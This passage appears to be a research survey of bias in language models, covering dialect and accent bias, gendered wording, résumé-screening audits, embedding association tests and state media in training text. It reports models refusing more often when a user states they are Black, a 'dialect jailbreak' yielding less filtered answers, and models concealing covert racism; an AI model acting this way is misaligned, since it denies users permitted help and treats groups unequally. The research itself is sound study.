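The overt descriptions improved greatly, while the covert ones changed only slightly and not to a statistically significant degree, so the gap between them widened. Hofmann and colleagues describe this as teaching models to conceal their racism. Their paper also offers the simpler explanation that the people who filter text and rate answers recognise an insult to Black people, but few of them check how a model treats African American English (AAE). Human feedback may not account for all of the improvement, since OpenAI also built GPT-3.5 on a newer base model.

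The German study found the reverse. Bui and colleagues repeated each test without the articles, telling the models only that one writer used standard German and the other a dialect. They also had the models write short profiles of the two people and recommend, for example, which of them should visit a stall hiring psychiatrists and which a stall hiring farmworkers. In these decision tasks, naming the dialect and using it produced significantly different results in 52 of 60 comparisons across models and traits. Naming it produced more bias in 88% of those 52.

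Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, also found that stating a user's identity could have a worse effect than writing in dialect, though they measured a different kind of outcome. They gave two open-weight models, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, the openings of 2,219 Wikipedia sentences on gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a one-sentence response. Some prompts introduced the user as a Black, Singaporean or white man who worked as a sales executive. Others gave no such details but wrote the instruction in AAE, Singaporean English or SAE. The models refused more often when the user claimed to be Black, and their answers were less similar to the Wikipedia text. They almost never refused the dialect prompts. Their answers to these were slightly closer to Wikipedia than their answers to plain SAE prompts, but more negative in tone, especially on politics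 and religion.

Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak" and worry that dialect speakers receive less filtered content. But a more negative answer is not always worse. One of the sentences begins "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of", and a good ending has to contain criticism. The dialect prompts are also artificial. The AAE one opens "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", and a model might respond differently to an AAE speaker's own question.

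The studies named different things, which may explain why their findings seem contradictory. Hofmann and colleagues named a race, while Bui and colleagues named a dialect, which is itself what carries the stigma. Developers have worked for years to stop models from insulting racial groups, but Bui and colleagues point out that dialect has received little such attention. On this explanation, naming a group improves a model's description only if developers have trained the model to be careful about that name. Results from older models support this explanation. When Hofmann and colleagues named Black people to GPT-2, its top adjectives included "dirty" and "suspicious", and GPT-3's included "aggressive" and "lazy".

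The same training could explain the refusals. A model that treats "Black" as a warning sign may give praise when asked to choose adjectives and refuse when asked to finish a sentence about religion. Haq and Saldías similarly propose that safety training makes models react to particular words.

There are other possible reasons for the difference. A label is unambiguous, whereas a model may not recognise a paragraph of Saterland Frisian. The models in the German study also had to choose between two writers in one prompt, which can increase bias. An experiment could settle much of this by giving the same models the same task with the writer's race named, the dialect named, the dialect used, or none of these.

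Increasing model size didn't remove the bias in either language. In Hofmann and colleagues' study, larger models predicted AAE text better but associated it more strongly with the old stereotypes. Bui and colleagues compared small and large versions of four model families, and in all 22 decision-task comparisons with a significant difference, the larger model was more biased against dialect text. A model can evidently process a dialect more accurately and still be more biased against its speakers, so developers should not assume that closing the accuracy gap also removes prejudice.

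### The replies that users get

Most people write to an assistant to ask for something, not to have their character assessed. *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (Fleisig, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined the replies such users receive. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 texts by native speakers of standard American English, standard British English and eight other varieties of English, including Nigerian English. Native speakers then rated the replies.

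Fleisig and colleagues found that replies to the other varieties of English were worse than replies to the two standard varieties, by 19% for stereotyping, 25% for demeaning content, 15% for condescension and 9% for comprehension. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both answered mostly in standard English. When the researchers asked the models to imitate the user's style, the replies showed poorer comprehension and were especially likely to stereotype. GPT-4's replies were warmer and showed better comprehension than GPT-3.5's, but stereotyped 18% more.

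Unlike word probabilities, these ratings show how a reply comes across to a person who speaks the variety. The comparison is less controlled, however, because the speakers wrote their own texts, so the content may have varied along with the dialect. People in different countries may also have different standards for what counts as condescending.

Newer models also tend to answer in Standard American English (SAE). *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open-weight assistants and found that they preferred SAE continuations even when the preceding text was in African American English (AAE). Like the reward models' higher scores for SAE answers, this preference is a fault only for some users, such as someone writing dialogue in AAE.

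#### Wording associated with women

Phrasing can matter even within the standard variety. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) had GPT-4 write two versions of each of 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters. One version added features that linguists have found more often in women's language: hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), expressive adjectives ("lovely"), and words such as "we" and "our". The other removed them. A typical pair is "Let's compose an email together to arrange our mid-year appraisal with our team" with the features and "Compose an email to schedule a Mid-year review with your team" without them.

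Four models answered both versions. Their replies to the wording associated with women were less formal for all three kinds of document. In emails and job applications, these replies also tended to use shorter words and simpler sentences. Van Koevering and Field describe them as shorter too, but word count differed significantly only in GPT-4's emails.

The researchers argue that the model was not simply copying the user's style, because the style of a request only weakly predicted the style of the reply. For example, the formality of an email request accounted for 3.7% of the variation in the formality of the reply. But that figure mixes the effect of the rewriting with all the other differences between requests, so copying could still have caused a small average difference. Politeness gives better evidence against copying, because the replies were equally polite even though the women's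 versions contained at least seven times as many polite expressions as the men's.

The printed example suggests another explanation. The reply to "Let's compose an email together" starts with "I'd be happy to help you" and introduces a draft, while the other reply begins with the subject line. If the measurements included such introductions, the replies could differ in formality even when the emails did not.

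The models also probably did not infer the user's gender and act on it. In another test, the researchers asked for each document to end with a man's or a woman's name, and the name made no measurable difference. The models may respond this way to hedged or collaborative requests no matter who writes them. Women would still be affected more if they write such requests more often, and a company that tested its model only by swapping names would miss the effect.

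How much they lose is unclear. Plain language helps in many emails, though a less formal job application could hurt an applicant. The rewritten prompts also contained more features such as hedges and tag questions than most real prompts do. In a large collection of ChatGPT conversations, 5.1% of full-sentence prompts had hedges and 0.66% had tag questions.

Notebookcheck's *MIT study warns Chatbots more likely to discourage certain groups* reports on an experiment in which researchers changed the style of patients' messages, for example by adding typing errors or dramatic wording, but kept the medical facts the same. The four models they tested gave different advice depending on the style, and more often told women to manage their symptoms at home.

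### Accents

Some assistants now take recorded speech directly, so researchers can test them with recorded voices, as Lambert tested human listeners. *VIBE* (2026) tested such models on open-ended tasks, using recordings of speakers with different first languages. It then repeated the test with a second set of recordings, in which 24 speakers read a wider range of sentences. The models with the most accent bias on the first set tended to have the most on the second. In both sets, accents made the largest difference when the model gave advice and the smallest when it reviewed a job candidate. On the second set, the average bias scores were 8.25 for advice and 1.97 for candidate reviews.

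*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) found a weaker effect. Accent made no significant difference across 2,880 ratings of how helpful the models' answers were. But when a language model compared answers side by side, the answers to speakers with Eastern European accents lost 192 times and won 142 times, not counting ties. The answers were almost always equally respectful, so any disadvantage was in the quality of the help. Users would find that hard to notice because they each see only their own answer.

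Multiple-choice questions leave less room for such differences. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) tested nine models on spoken questions and found them relatively robust to demographic differences between speakers. The language of the question and the order of the options mattered much more.

Accent experiments are harder to control than written ones. Recordings of two people reading the same sentence differ in pitch, speed and sound quality as well as accent, and with 24 speakers a few unusual voices can affect the result. Lambert avoided this problem by using the same people for both recordings. Researchers could do the same today with bilingual or bidialectal speakers, or with a synthetic voice in several accents. However, synthetic accents may be as unnatural as AAE produced by a rule-based program.

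### From probabilities to decisions

A change in a word's probability does not always change a decision. Suppose a model gives "accept" a probability of 60% after an SAE application and 55% after the same application in AAE. If it always writes the more probable word, it accepts both applicants. If the probabilities are 52% and 47%, it accepts only the SAE applicant. A small average shift can therefore matter a great deal to people near the borderline and not at all to others. If a landlord's software ranks applicants by the probability itself, even a small shift can change their order.

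Abdullah warned in the interview with Smith that ordinary tests, which examine only a model's final text, can miss this kind of bias. In the German study, though, the bias was clear in the final text. GPT-5 Mini made the stereotypical recommendation about education more than 95% of the time when given only the two writing samples. The intermediate profiles that it and other models wrote often gave the standard German writer a title such as "professor".

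The trials Hofmann and colleagues set up are much further from real use. The model decides a murder case from a tweet about bad dreams, which no court does, and the researchers oppose using language models for such decisions. Because the prompt contains no real evidence, almost nothing but the dialect can influence the answer. A tenant's application also contains an income and references, which could leave the dialect with little influence or give the model something else to interpret unfavourably. The percentages from these experiments are therefore not estimates of how many people a deployed system would reject.

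How much these experiments matter in practice depends on where organisations let models see how people write or talk. UChicago News' *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds* gives the example of an employer who uses AI to scan applicants' social media, where people are more likely to write in AAE than in a cover letter. Some companies already use AI to transcribe job interviews and score candidates on clarity, keywords or sentiment, according to Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025). Speakers of AAE could lose marks in these interviews both because the software transcribes their words incorrectly and because a model gives lower scores to AAE wording that was transcribed correctly. Axios also reports that schools use voice AI for oral reading tests, in which a child who reads "building" as "buildin'" may be marked wrong despite reading the word correctly.

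## Experiments with group names, word associations and hiring

Many experiments on bias use a name or a label, instead of a dialect, to signal a group. A researcher might put "Emily" on one copy of a résumé and "Lakisha" on another, or ask a model which words go with "Black" and which with "white". Names are easy to swap, so these experiments can be very large, but their results conflict. Some hiring audits find that models prefer white or male applicants, while others find the reverse, sometimes for the same model.

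### Words as positions

Researchers first measured such associations in word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. GloVe, a widely used method, starts by counting how often each pair of words occurs close together in a large collection of text. It gives each word a list of random numbers, often 300 of them. It then adjusts the lists so that multiplying two words' lists number by number and adding up the results gives roughly the logarithm of the pair's count, after a correction for how common each word is. Words that appear near the same words, such as "doctor" and "nurse", end up with similar lists. The numbers work like coordinates, so a researcher can measure how closely two words point in the same direction.

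In 2017 the computer scientist Aylin Caliskan and colleagues turned this into a test of bias. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words into categories by pressing keys. As Lin and Li (2025), in *Implicit Bias in LLMs*, explain, the adaptation assumes that people respond faster to words that are close in meaning. Caliskan and colleagues replaced speed with cosine similarity, the measure Yang later used to compare gradients. For a word w and two sets of attribute words, A and B, they calculated

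s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B.

They then compared two sets of target words, X and Y:

d = [mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y] / standard deviation of s over all words in X and Y.

Suppose X is a set of men's names, Y a set of women's names, A a set of career words and B a set of family words. If "John" has an average similarity of 0.30 to the career words and 0.20 to the family words, its score is the difference, 0.10. If "Amy" has averages of 0.22 and 0.34, its score is −0.12. Dividing the difference between the two groups' average scores by the standard deviation puts different tests on one scale.

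In word embeddings trained on Common Crawl, European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were. Men's names were closer to words about careers, and women's names were closer to words about family. These results closely reflect the text the embeddings were trained on. *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep* reports that many of the same associations appear in word counts from everyday language, including children's books and television shows.

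### Associations in chat models

An embedding of this kind gives a word the same position in every sentence. Chat models compute a new representation for each context, and companies often keep those representations private. Researchers can still test the models by asking them to sort words.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) first confirmed in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* that GPT-4 did well on existing bias benchmarks. One benchmark includes questions such as which of two unemployed people, one Black and one white, did not work hard enough to keep their job. When the text gave too little information to decide, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time.

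They then gave chat models a list of words and two labels, such as "Julia" and "Ben", and told them to write one label after each word. As in the German dialect study, the score is the sum of the two labels' shares of stereotypical words, minus 1. In one reply about school subjects, GPT-4 assigned seven subjects to "girl", five of them in the arts and humanities, and seven to "boy", five of them in science and mathematics. The score is therefore 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. In another reply, it labelled all eight pleasant words "white" and all eight unpleasant words "black", which gives the maximum score of 1.

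The full study tested eight models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and several versions of Llama 2, with 33,600 prompts on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. On average, the models showed bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes. The exceptions were associations with Hispanic and Asian names.

A high score does not necessarily mean a strong association. The prompt does not offer "neither" as an answer, so a model that leans only slightly towards one label may still choose it every time. The race result also depends partly on the labels. Associations with the word "black" were stronger than those with African names, perhaps because English uses the word in negative phrases such as "a black mood".

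Bai and colleagues also tested the models' decisions by having each model write short profiles of two people and then assign each person one of two tasks. GPT-4 tended to have Ben lead a workshop on management and Julia lead one on weddings. It also tended to recommend a Black candidate for a secretarial job and a white candidate for an executive job. The bias was weaker than in the word lists but again appeared for 19 of the 21 stereotypes. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* adapted this test to medicine and found that about 66% of valid decisions followed the discriminatory pattern.

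Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 complete both tasks in a single prompt to test whether its associations predicted its decisions. A rise of 1 in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7, enough to raise a probability of 50% to 73%. But GPT-4 made each decision just after completing a closely matched word list, so it may partly have been staying consistent with its earlier answers. The evidence would be better if associations in one conversation predicted decisions in another.

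GPT-4 was also less biased when it considered one person at a time instead of comparing people side by side, and it then usually agreed that a female student should study science.

### Who gets the interview

Economists have long sent employers applications that differ only in the applicant's name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) recounts a 2004 experiment in Boston and Chicago in which applications with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. A later experiment, with about 83,000 applications to large American companies, found a callback gap of 1.6 percentage points among jobs at the same employer.

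In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Wilson and Caliskan used embedding models to rank résumés by their cosine similarity to a job description, as a recruiter's search tool might, making more than three million comparisons. According to Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, résumés with white-associated names were favored in 85.1% of tests and those with Black-associated names in 8.6%. These figures show how often each group was favored, but not by how much.

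Gao and colleagues gave 14 chat models the economists' task. They took 6,006 real job postings and made four pairs of applicants for each, identical except for a distinctively Black or white name. The models saw one applicant at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to a telephone interview. GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. The difference of 510, out of 24,024 pairs, is a gap of 2.12 percentage points. None of the newer models significantly favoured white applicants, and most favoured Black ones. Results for gender were similar:

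| Model | Favoured race, gap in points | Favoured gender, gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | White, 2.12 | Men, 1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | Women, 5.80 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Black, 1.04 | Women, 2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Black, 0.67 | Women, 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Black, 0.37 | No clear gap |
| GPT-5.4 mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

The gaps of 0.18 and 0.37 points would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The largest race gap among the newer models was 3.01 points in favour of Black applicants, in the small Llama 3.1 8B.

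Other recent audits found larger gaps, or none. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open-weight models on 111 real résumés from information technology. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. The models showed little bias in short prompts like those of earlier studies. When they added details such as a company's name, location and description of its culture, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates.

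For *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They used 12 profiles each for hiring, lending and medical triage, with 40 names that signalled race and gender. The models rated applicants, accepted or rejected them, and ranked them in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

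A null result is informative only if the experiment could have detected a bias. Vohra and Ravikiran inserted artificial disparities into their triage data and reliably detected the larger ones. After adding more rankings of job applicants, they could rule out an average penalty for Black applicants of more than 0.052 places in a list of four. For lending and triage, they could rule out only larger disparities.

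### Why the results conflict

Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training explains the reversal. They propose that early models reproduced the preference for white applicants in their pre-training text, that later training overcorrected, and that better methods then brought some models close to neutral. The explanation fits OpenAI's models, which went from favouring white names to favouring Black ones to no clear gap. But the study includes only one model from 2023 and did not vary the training. Researchers could test the idea directly by giving the same résumés to Olmo 3 before and after post-training.

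Differences between model generations also can't explain why two audits of GPT-3.5 Turbo found opposite gender biases. For *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), An, Huang and colleagues randomly combined education, experience and skills from 25,000 real résumés to create about 361,000 fictitious applicants, whom five models scored from 0 to 100. *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), the researchers' summary for VoxDev, reports that all five gave women higher scores. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured women by about 0.45 points, whereas in Gao and colleagues' audit it favoured men. The two teams may have used different versions of the model, but they also gave it different tasks, since An and Huang's team asked for scores and Gao's asked for decisions.

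#### Race and gender together

An and colleagues' experiment also shows how an average can hide a bias. Compared with white men, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave Black women 0.38 points more, white women 0.22 more and Black men 0.30 less. The four groups were equal in size, so an audit that compared all Black applicants with all white ones would have found a difference of only about 0.07 points. If an employer interviewed everyone who scored at least 80, the model's bias would raise a Black woman's chance of an interview by 1.7 percentage points and lower a Black man's by 1.4.

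The ranking of these groups also varies across studies. Black women ranked first here, but *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an audit of models' advice, using 42 prompt templates, in which they received the least favourable outcomes.

#### Scores, salaries and choices

Within one study, the same models can favour or disadvantage a group depending on the type of answer they are asked for. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B preferred women when choosing among candidates but gave women lower salaries when assessing candidates one at a time. A question about salary may lead a model to predict what people earn rather than judge what an applicant deserves, so it could favour women for interviews and still reproduce the pay gap.

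*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in salaries. The researchers made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and had five models estimate salaries, first as an ordinary recruiter and then as a senior one. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for men than for women. The models were mostly older ones, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini.

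The versions also differed in wording, with phrases such as "people manager" in the women's and "technical lead" in the men's. When the researchers varied names and wording separately in 300 résumés, a man's name, title and pronouns raised the pay estimate in three of four models acting as the ordinary recruiter and in one of four acting as the senior one. The masculine wording raised it in all eight cases. A woman whose manager describes her as "understanding" could therefore lose money even if the software never sees her name. The work histories were identical, although the descriptions may seem relevant to pay.

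Ranking can also produce different results from rating. Lukk gave 14 models requests for help with rent, medical bills or education. When the models rated requests separately on a five-point scale, they gave Black claimants 0.09 points more than white ones. When they ranked requests together, they placed Asian claimants 0.067 positions behind white ones and showed no clear difference for Black claimants. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for such a reversal in hiring, lending and triage and found none, but they did find that applicants gained 0.11 places by being first in the list. That gain is about as large as any effect of race they measured, so an audit that does not vary the order could confuse the two.

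#### Obvious tests and realistic prompts

Models may also respond differently when a test is obvious. When the models Lukk tested divided $10,000 among people whose requests differed only in the name, almost all split it equally. When the requests also had different stories, the average gap between racial groups rose from $36 to $121. Lukk suggests that models recognise the simpler prompts as tests of bias, or have learned to respond carefully to prompts of that form.

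Vohra and Ravikiran's experiment weakens this interpretation. Their models gave tied ranks to identical applicants when only the names differed, and also when only a hobby differed, so the ties between names are not necessarily a sign of a hidden preference. The larger gap in Lukk's study may also be partly noise, because it is an average of the size of each model's gap, regardless of direction. Once models stop splitting the money equally, random variation alone makes that average larger.

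The results of Karvonen and Marks are harder to attribute to noise, since the gaps were large and always in the same direction. The gaps stayed about the same size when the researchers removed one possible cause, the language about diversity in Meta's description of its culture. Gaps also appeared when a résumé gave no name but mentioned membership in an alumni group from a historically Black college. Asking the model for reasons before its decision removed the gap in one setting, but the gap returned when the prompt told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The stated reasons never mentioned race or gender, so an employer could not have noticed the bias by reading them.

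A gap between two groups does not show whether a model favours one or penalises the other. To distinguish these, *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with names to nameless copies. A Claude model gave a strong finance résumé higher scores for Black, Hispanic and white applicants than for the nameless copy, while a Gemini model gave a weak one lower scores for all three groups than for its nameless copy.

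Most of these audits measure a number or a yes-or-no answer, but recruiters may read a model-written summary. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly a million such summaries by four models. The facts stayed largely the same whatever the applicant's name, but the evaluative wording varied slightly, mostly in the unusually positive or negative summaries. In a simulation where another language model made the hiring decision, this variation made decisions less stable in both directions rather than consistently harming one group. An audit that compared only averages could miss this, even though individual applicants would gain or lose because of their names.

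### What the tests measure

The disagreement over hiring is one reason to ask what tests of bias measure. Many stereotype benchmarks contain pairs of sentences and count how often a model gives the more stereotypical one a higher probability. Keita and colleagues cite a 2021 inventory in which Blodgett and others found unstated assumptions in four benchmarks. Such assumptions can cause problems. Suppose a model gives "The Norwegian sailor was rude" a higher probability than "The Nigerian sailor was rude". The cause may be that people write about Norwegian sailors more often. Anyone who uses this pair to test for bias also assumes that rudeness is a stereotype about one of these nationalities, and that a difference in probability would harm someone.

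Tests meant to measure the same bias can give different results. *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (Liang and Mahmoud, 2025), a small study of GPT-4 in five languages, found that age bias was the lowest of the biases measured on a question-answering benchmark but the highest on a word association test. A developer who used only one of these tests could look for harm in the wrong place.

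#### Bias or fact

Some associations in word embeddings match employment statistics. Caliskan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between how close occupations were to words for women in their embeddings and the share of women in those occupations in the United States. Linking "nurse" with women is accurate in that sense, but no comparable fact could justify linking African American names with unpleasant words.

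An accurate association can still be a bad basis for a decision. Women earn less than men on average, so a lower salary estimate for a woman may be a good prediction, but an employer who uses it to set her pay helps keep the gap in place. In résumé screening, the employer can see the applicant's own qualifications and has little reason to rely on group averages. Accuracy also may not explain the preferences Wilson and Caliskan found, since Brookings reports that the disparities in their results did not necessarily match existing disparities in the workforce.

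Bai and colleagues point out that removing every association from a model might leave it unable to recognise a stereotype. Their point resembles Goldberg's argument for modelling language as people use it. They recommend using their test to find areas that need investigation.

#### Tests designed for people

The human test measures speed because people have little time to adjust a fast response. In the version for chat models, the model writes labels, and there is no equivalent measure of speed. Bai and colleagues warn against comparing its scores with people's. They use "implicit" only to mean that the test measures associations indirectly, and do not claim that a model has an unconscious mind. Psychologists disagree about how well the human test predicts behaviour.

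The value of the adapted test therefore depends largely on whether it predicts what models do in other tasks. So far the evidence is mixed. In Bai and colleagues' decision tasks, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus were the most biased against marginalised groups, yet Claude 3 Haiku, from the same family, strongly favoured women in Gao and colleagues' audit. The models and tasks differ, so these results do not directly contradict each other. Researchers could test this by giving many models both the word lists and the same matched résumés. If the models with the most stereotypical associations treated applicants no less equally than other models did, the association test would be of little use to an employer choosing a model for hiring.

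Résumé audits don't isolate the effect of race, because a name also suggests education, income and citizenship. A model that scores "Emily" above "Lakisha" could be responding to class as well as race.

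## Comparisons across languages and owners

A chatbot can give very different answers to the same political question in Chinese and in English. Researchers use such differences to study who has the power to shape a model's wording. Governments can regulate the companies that make models, and owners can change a model's training or instructions. A government that controls the press may also influence foreign models it has no authority over, because developers train models on what that press publishes.

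Waight, Yang and colleagues argue in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026) that public debate has focused on direct control and overlooked the press. They studied *state-coordinated media*, news that a government scripts or selects for publication. Their argument rests on six studies, five about China and one comparing 37 countries.

### From official scripts to a model's answers

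The Chinese Communist Party's Publicity Department scripts some of the articles that newspapers print. Waight and colleagues collected 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They looked for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of training text made from Common Crawl. They compared the five-word sequences in each web page with those in each article and counted a match when the cosine similarity was at least 0.2. Two research assistants checked pairs just above this threshold and attributed 86% and 95% of them to copying.

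About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents (1.64%) matched. Pages about football and the weather matched at roughly that rate, while pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions matched at rates from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching pages came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of this text. The ten sites with the most matches included a site for reading novels and a biotechnology company's site.

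The researchers also report that state-coordinated text was 41 times as common as Wikipedia. That figure compares state-coordinated wording copied onto any site with pages from Wikipedia's own site. When they searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, which is a fairer comparison, state-coordinated text was 12 times as common.

Companies keep the training text of commercial models private, so the second study tested indirectly whether it included state-coordinated media. Waight and colleagues selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases distinctive of such media and gave the first ten words of each to five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed phrases typical of the general Chinese web.

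Many of these phrases are slogans that officials repeat widely, such as calls to "enhance the Four Consciousnesses". A model that completes one has probably seen official language, but not necessarily a scripted newspaper article. The definition of a near copy was also fairly loose. One phrase described countries that want to develop faster while keeping their independence, and a completion that ended with keeping their "unique culture" instead still counted. Three-sentence passages picked at random from scripted articles provided stronger evidence, because models could complete some of those too.

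In the third study, the researchers gave Llama 2, an open-weight model trained on very little Chinese, extra pre-training on up to 64,000 documents of one kind: scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled papers on the same topics, or general Chinese web text with the state-coordinated matches removed. They then trained each version to answer questions and compared its answers with those of a version that had no extra pre-training.

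After training on 6,400 scripted news articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original version to almost 80% of Chinese-language questions about China, where 50% would mean no change. Unscripted news and general web text also made answers more favourable, but less so. Asked whether China was an autocracy, the original version and the one trained on general web text answered that it was. The version trained on unscripted news called the system a hybrid, and the one trained on scripted news answered that "China is a democratic country".

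This is the paper's best evidence of cause, because the researchers controlled the model's training text, but it is poor evidence of how much the articles have changed commercial models. The researchers trained Llama 2 on the articles last, and text used late in training tends to influence a model more. A commercial model is trained on the same articles mixed in with trillions of other tokens.

The extra training changed answers most in Chinese, and the effect spilled over most strongly into traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters, and therefore tokens, with simplified Chinese. English answers changed less. If commercial models have been trained on the same material, their answers should also be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English.

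### The same question in two languages

To test that prediction, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 questions about Chinese leaders, institutions and politics in both languages. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair in one language without knowing which answer came from which prompt. The research assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions that were not about China, they did so 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance.

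The researchers repeated the test on more models, with a language model as the judge. The judge chose the answer to the Chinese prompt in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. These percentages don't measure how much the answers differed, so a slightly warmer adjective counts the same as a denial that China is an autocracy.

The fifth study used real questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, taken from ChatGPT conversations and two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The difference between languages remained. Chinese politics came up in only about 1.7% of the Chinese-language ChatGPT conversations. In a hand-checked sample, nearly half of the political requests were for new text, such as school essays or work documents, so a model's wording may reach readers who never used the chatbot.

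The last study looked beyond China. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language, so that the local press is likely to supply much of the text in that language. They asked four models, in the national language and in English, about each country's leaders and institutions, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index from Reporters Without Borders. The less free the press, the more often the answer in the national language was more favourable than the one in English. Where the press was freest, the two languages were about even, or English was slightly more favourable.

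The researchers call this result correlational because nobody can assign press freedom to countries at random. Besides press freedom, Turkmenistan and Norway differ in wealth, in the amount of text online and in how well models write their languages. A model that writes Turkmen poorly might give short, bland answers that a judge mistakes for approval. The researchers ruled out some alternative explanations. For example, the pattern was specific to questions about the country itself, and it mostly held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison language.

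The six studies are more convincing together because each supplies evidence that another lacks. The search of CulturaX shows that developers can easily pick up state-coordinated text, and the completed phrases suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic did. The Llama experiment shows that such text can change answers, especially in Chinese, and the audits find the same pattern in commercial products. The results from 37 countries make it less likely that the cause is peculiar to China. Nobody has trained a model of commercial size with and without the text, which would be extremely expensive.

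#### Repeats on newer models

Companies had retired most of the audited models by the time *Nature* published the paper, so the researchers repeated several studies on newer ones and put the results on a companion website. *Model Audit* covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine still gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. In *Cross-National Audit*, countries with less press freedom still tended to get more favourable answers in their national language.

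According to *Memorization Evidence*, newer and larger models also complete more of the official phrases. Part of that rise may come from a change in method. The researchers told the newer models to continue the text without commenting on it, but reused answers from the older models that they had collected without this instruction.

The repeated audits also leave out any question that a model refused to answer in either language. This makes the remaining comparisons cleaner but hides one form of censorship. If a model criticises a leader in English but refuses to discuss the same leader in Chinese, that question is left out of the results.

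### Political text from other sources

China's press is unusually large, so Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, measured how much state media from around the world appears in training text. Their definition of state media was broader than Waight and colleagues' and included independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. They found 118 million articles from 136 countries in FineWeb, a public collection of web text, and labelled each outlet as government-controlled or independent.

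State media made up well under 1% of the English pages, but controlled outlets' share of those state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled around 2016. The number from independent outlets fell sharply in 2024, probably because their publishers began to block the programs that collect web pages. When a broadcaster blocks AI companies in this way, a larger share of the remaining text comes from governments that want their text copied.

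Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year, and the agency behind Voice of America had just been relabeled from independent to controlled. With the 2022 labels, the share still rises, from 33% to 82%, so the trend does not depend on that relabeling.

Languages with little text online are much more exposed to state media. It supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages, 8.3% of the Turkmen ones and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones, but only 0.2% of the Chinese ones. The Chinese figure is lower than the one from Waight and colleagues partly because Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own sites, not copies elsewhere. A high share does not always mean government control, since all the pages counted as state media in Māori and Scottish Gaelic came from independent broadcasters. Waight and colleagues found signs that official vaccination advice, which few people would call propaganda,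 reaches models in a similar way.

These outlets differ in wording that a discourse analyst would notice. Li and colleagues quote Russian state media as reporting, in English, that "the Crimea peninsula rejoined Russia", and Ukrainian state media as reporting that "Russia annexed Ukraine's Crimea peninsula". The Russian version makes Crimea the actor, and "rejoined" implies that it once belonged to Russia. The Ukrainian version makes Russia the actor, and "Ukraine's" implies that Crimea belongs to Ukraine. Among the English articles that the researchers compared, state-controlled Russian outlets had published about 50 times as many as state-controlled Ukrainian ones, although private news organisations also write about Crimea.

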